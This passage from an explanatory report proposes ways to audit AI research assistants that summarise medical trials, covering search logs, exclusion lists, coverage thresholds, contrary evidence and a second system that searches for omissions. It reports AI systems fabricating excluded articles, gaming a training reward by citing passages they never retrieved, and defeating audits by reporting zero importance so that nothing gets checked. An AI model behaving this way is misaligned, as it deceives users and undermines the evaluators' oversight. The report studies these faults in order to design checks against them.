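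The third part is a search log that lists every query, every record returned and every page opened. A list of citations cannot replace it, since *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes audits in which the pages systems visited differed from those they cited. The search software should write the log, because models can make up a search history. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports that ChatGPT gave reasons for excluding nonexistent articles. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, found that a system could get a high training reward by citing passages it had never retrieved. A penalty targeting this behavior stopped it in their tests. An evaluator can catch both faults by checking titles against the log.

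A detailed log also lets the evaluator correct for a skewed search. Xiao's team predicted the result of every study in the pool. For each study the agent read, they then divided the prediction error by the probability that the agent would reach and choose that study. An error on a study the agent had a 5% chance of opening counts ten times as much as the same error on one it had a 50% chance of opening. After the team damped the largest corrections, the method made the estimate 39% less sensitive to the order of the search results, but only 9% more accurate. The method requires a known pool of studies and recorded probabilities, which commercial products do not normally give to outsiders.

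Fourth, the system should list the studies it excluded and the criterion each one failed. The broad migraine search returned 500 records, so the list would have about 480 entries and almost no user would read it. An evaluator could check a random sample of 30.

The fifth part is the date of the search. The date alone is weak evidence that the search covered recent work, because tools with access to the same literature differ in how much recent work they find. *DeepER-Med* (2026) reports that about 45% of the studies its own system retrieved were from the past five years, compared with 34% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

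Last, the rule must say what share of the evidence is enough, and a worst-case calculation can help set it. The specialist cited six of the 20 trials, five of them favourable. If the other 14 were all unfavourable, the true share of favourable trials would be 5 in 20 (25%), and if they were all favourable it would be 19 in 20 (95%). The width of this range always equals the share of trials left out. If an answer covered 18 trials, eight of them favourable, the true share would be between 40% and 50%, which is enough to say that the drug has not succeeded in most of its trials.

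Counting trials can mislead when the trials differ in size. An answer that left out trial C, the largest of the three in the earlier pooling example, would cover two-thirds of the trials but only 24% of the statistical weight. Any minimum share of the evidence that an answer must cover should therefore be measured by weight where the evaluator can calculate it.

Most of this rule is inference from human reviews:

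| Part of the rule | Evidence from human reviews | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else sets the criteria | Different criteria can reverse a close comparison | None |
| Criteria fixed before the search | Reviewers often change plans, perhaps towards significant results | One AI-run review did this, with no comparison |
| Search log | Librarians found errors in most published searches | Xiao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested uses for it |
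| Exclusions with reasons | Written reasons let researchers trace disagreements | ChatGPT invented some entries |
| Search date | Half of reviews had a reason for an update within 5.5 years | Tools differ in how much recent work they retrieve |
| Minimum share | Short searches seldom reversed a conclusion | None |

### Full coverage

The most demanding option is to require the system to account for every eligible study. AI tools are not yet reliable enough to meet this requirement. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a 2026 scoping review, concludes that language models can write a search but cannot yet carry out retrieval or screening with the rigour a systematic review needs. One language-processing tool it covers had a precision of 88% but a recall of 40%.

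Checking also takes a lot of work, because the evaluator needs the full list of studies, and compiling one means doing a systematic review. Existing reviews can supply lists for test questions. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) offers many of them but notes that a review's reference list contains background reading as well as the included studies. Evaluators should also prefer reviews published after the model's training data ends, because the model may have memorized the lists in earlier ones.

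A company could meet the requirement and still mislead readers by citing all 20 migraine trials but describing the eight favourable ones in detail and the other 12 in a single clause. Longer source lists may not help readers either. In the 2025 audit, YouChat listed 57 sources per answer but did not cite two-thirds of them in the text.

### The strongest contrary evidence

A less demanding rule would require every answer to state the best evidence against its conclusion. Cattan's results suggest that models can do something close to this if told to look for conflict. But when the sources agreed, the same instruction lowered the share of appropriate answers from 78.4% to 74.7%. The models typically erred on such questions by hedging.

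Some developers would fix the balance of evidence in advance. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a filter that sits between the search and the model and passes on two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. They tested it on 210 controversial questions after adding true but one-sided documents to the collection, which had shifted the answers of all four models. Combined with an instruction to be balanced, the filter moved the average answer 0.11 to 0.35 closer to neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. A quota suits questions with no accepted answer, but it would be a bad rule for treatments, because readers would still see a debate if 19 of 20 trials had found a drug useless.

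A rule requiring the strongest contrary evidence needs to define "strongest". Otherwise the specialist could satisfy it by pointing to the one unfavourable trial he cited, which might be tiny. The strongest evidence could be defined, for example, as the contrary trial with the most statistical weight among those at low risk of bias. The evaluator could then show a breach by producing one such trial with more weight than the one cited, without knowing every relevant trial. This is the option's main advantage, though none of the studies above tested such a rule on AI answers.

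### A second system that looks for omissions

Menick's team suggested the third option in 2022. The best evidence for it comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions one AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, and in others two advisers argued opposite sides. Each format had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser. In the 140 sessions where the person started out right and a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

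The ten-point gap probably overstates the benefit, because the single adviser was wrong about half the time by design, which is presumably worse than a commercial system. Each session also took about 11 minutes, so checking 100 claims would take about 18 hours and correct about seven judgements. Replacing the human judge with a cheap model may not work (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

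Unlike the debaters, who had the sources in front of them, a system looking for omissions has to find what is absent. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones, because a missing item leaves a reviewer nothing to challenge. The answer keys were not literature reviews, but the finding probably applies to those too. The second system should therefore run its own search from the same criteria before it reads the first system's answer.

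A second search should differ from the first as much as possible. Two runs of one model tend to miss the same studies. Alemohammad's team found that models from different companies share preferences, so they don't consider switching companies enough. A different database or a human searcher might add more.

If the evaluator rewards the second system for every omission it reports, the system will report many irrelevant papers. If 3 of 30 reported papers are eligible and each takes five minutes to check, the evaluator spends two and a half hours to find three trials. Rewarding only confirmed omissions and penalizing false ones would discourage this. None of these studies tested such rewards on AI systems.

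### Checks that do not depend on the answer

All three options fail if the evaluator checks only what the answer mentions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a related case, in which a model reports how much each of five factors influenced a hiring decision. If auditors check each factor in proportion to its reported importance, the model's best strategy is to report zero for all five, because then the auditors check nothing. The paper proposes spending a fixed part of the auditing budget regardless of what the model reports.

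A company whose evaluators verify only cited trials has a reason to cite fewer of them. The specialist left out 11 unfavourable trials. An evaluator who drew five trials at random from the list of 20 would pick at least one of those 11 more than 99% of the time. Once the list exists, this check takes little work.

For most questions, no list of the relevant studies exists, so it would be sensible to check some answers more thoroughly than others. Developers would run the slant test and measure coverage on questions that recent systematic reviews have answered. Every answer given to users would state its search date and cite the strongest contrary trial, and a second system would repeat the search for a random sample of answers. Where a good systematic review exists, the answer should cite it first.

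Evaluators can test the second system by deleting known trials from an answer and checking how many it identifies as missing. If it identifies four out of five, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but an estimate from five trials is very rough and, as with any test on known studies, probably too high.
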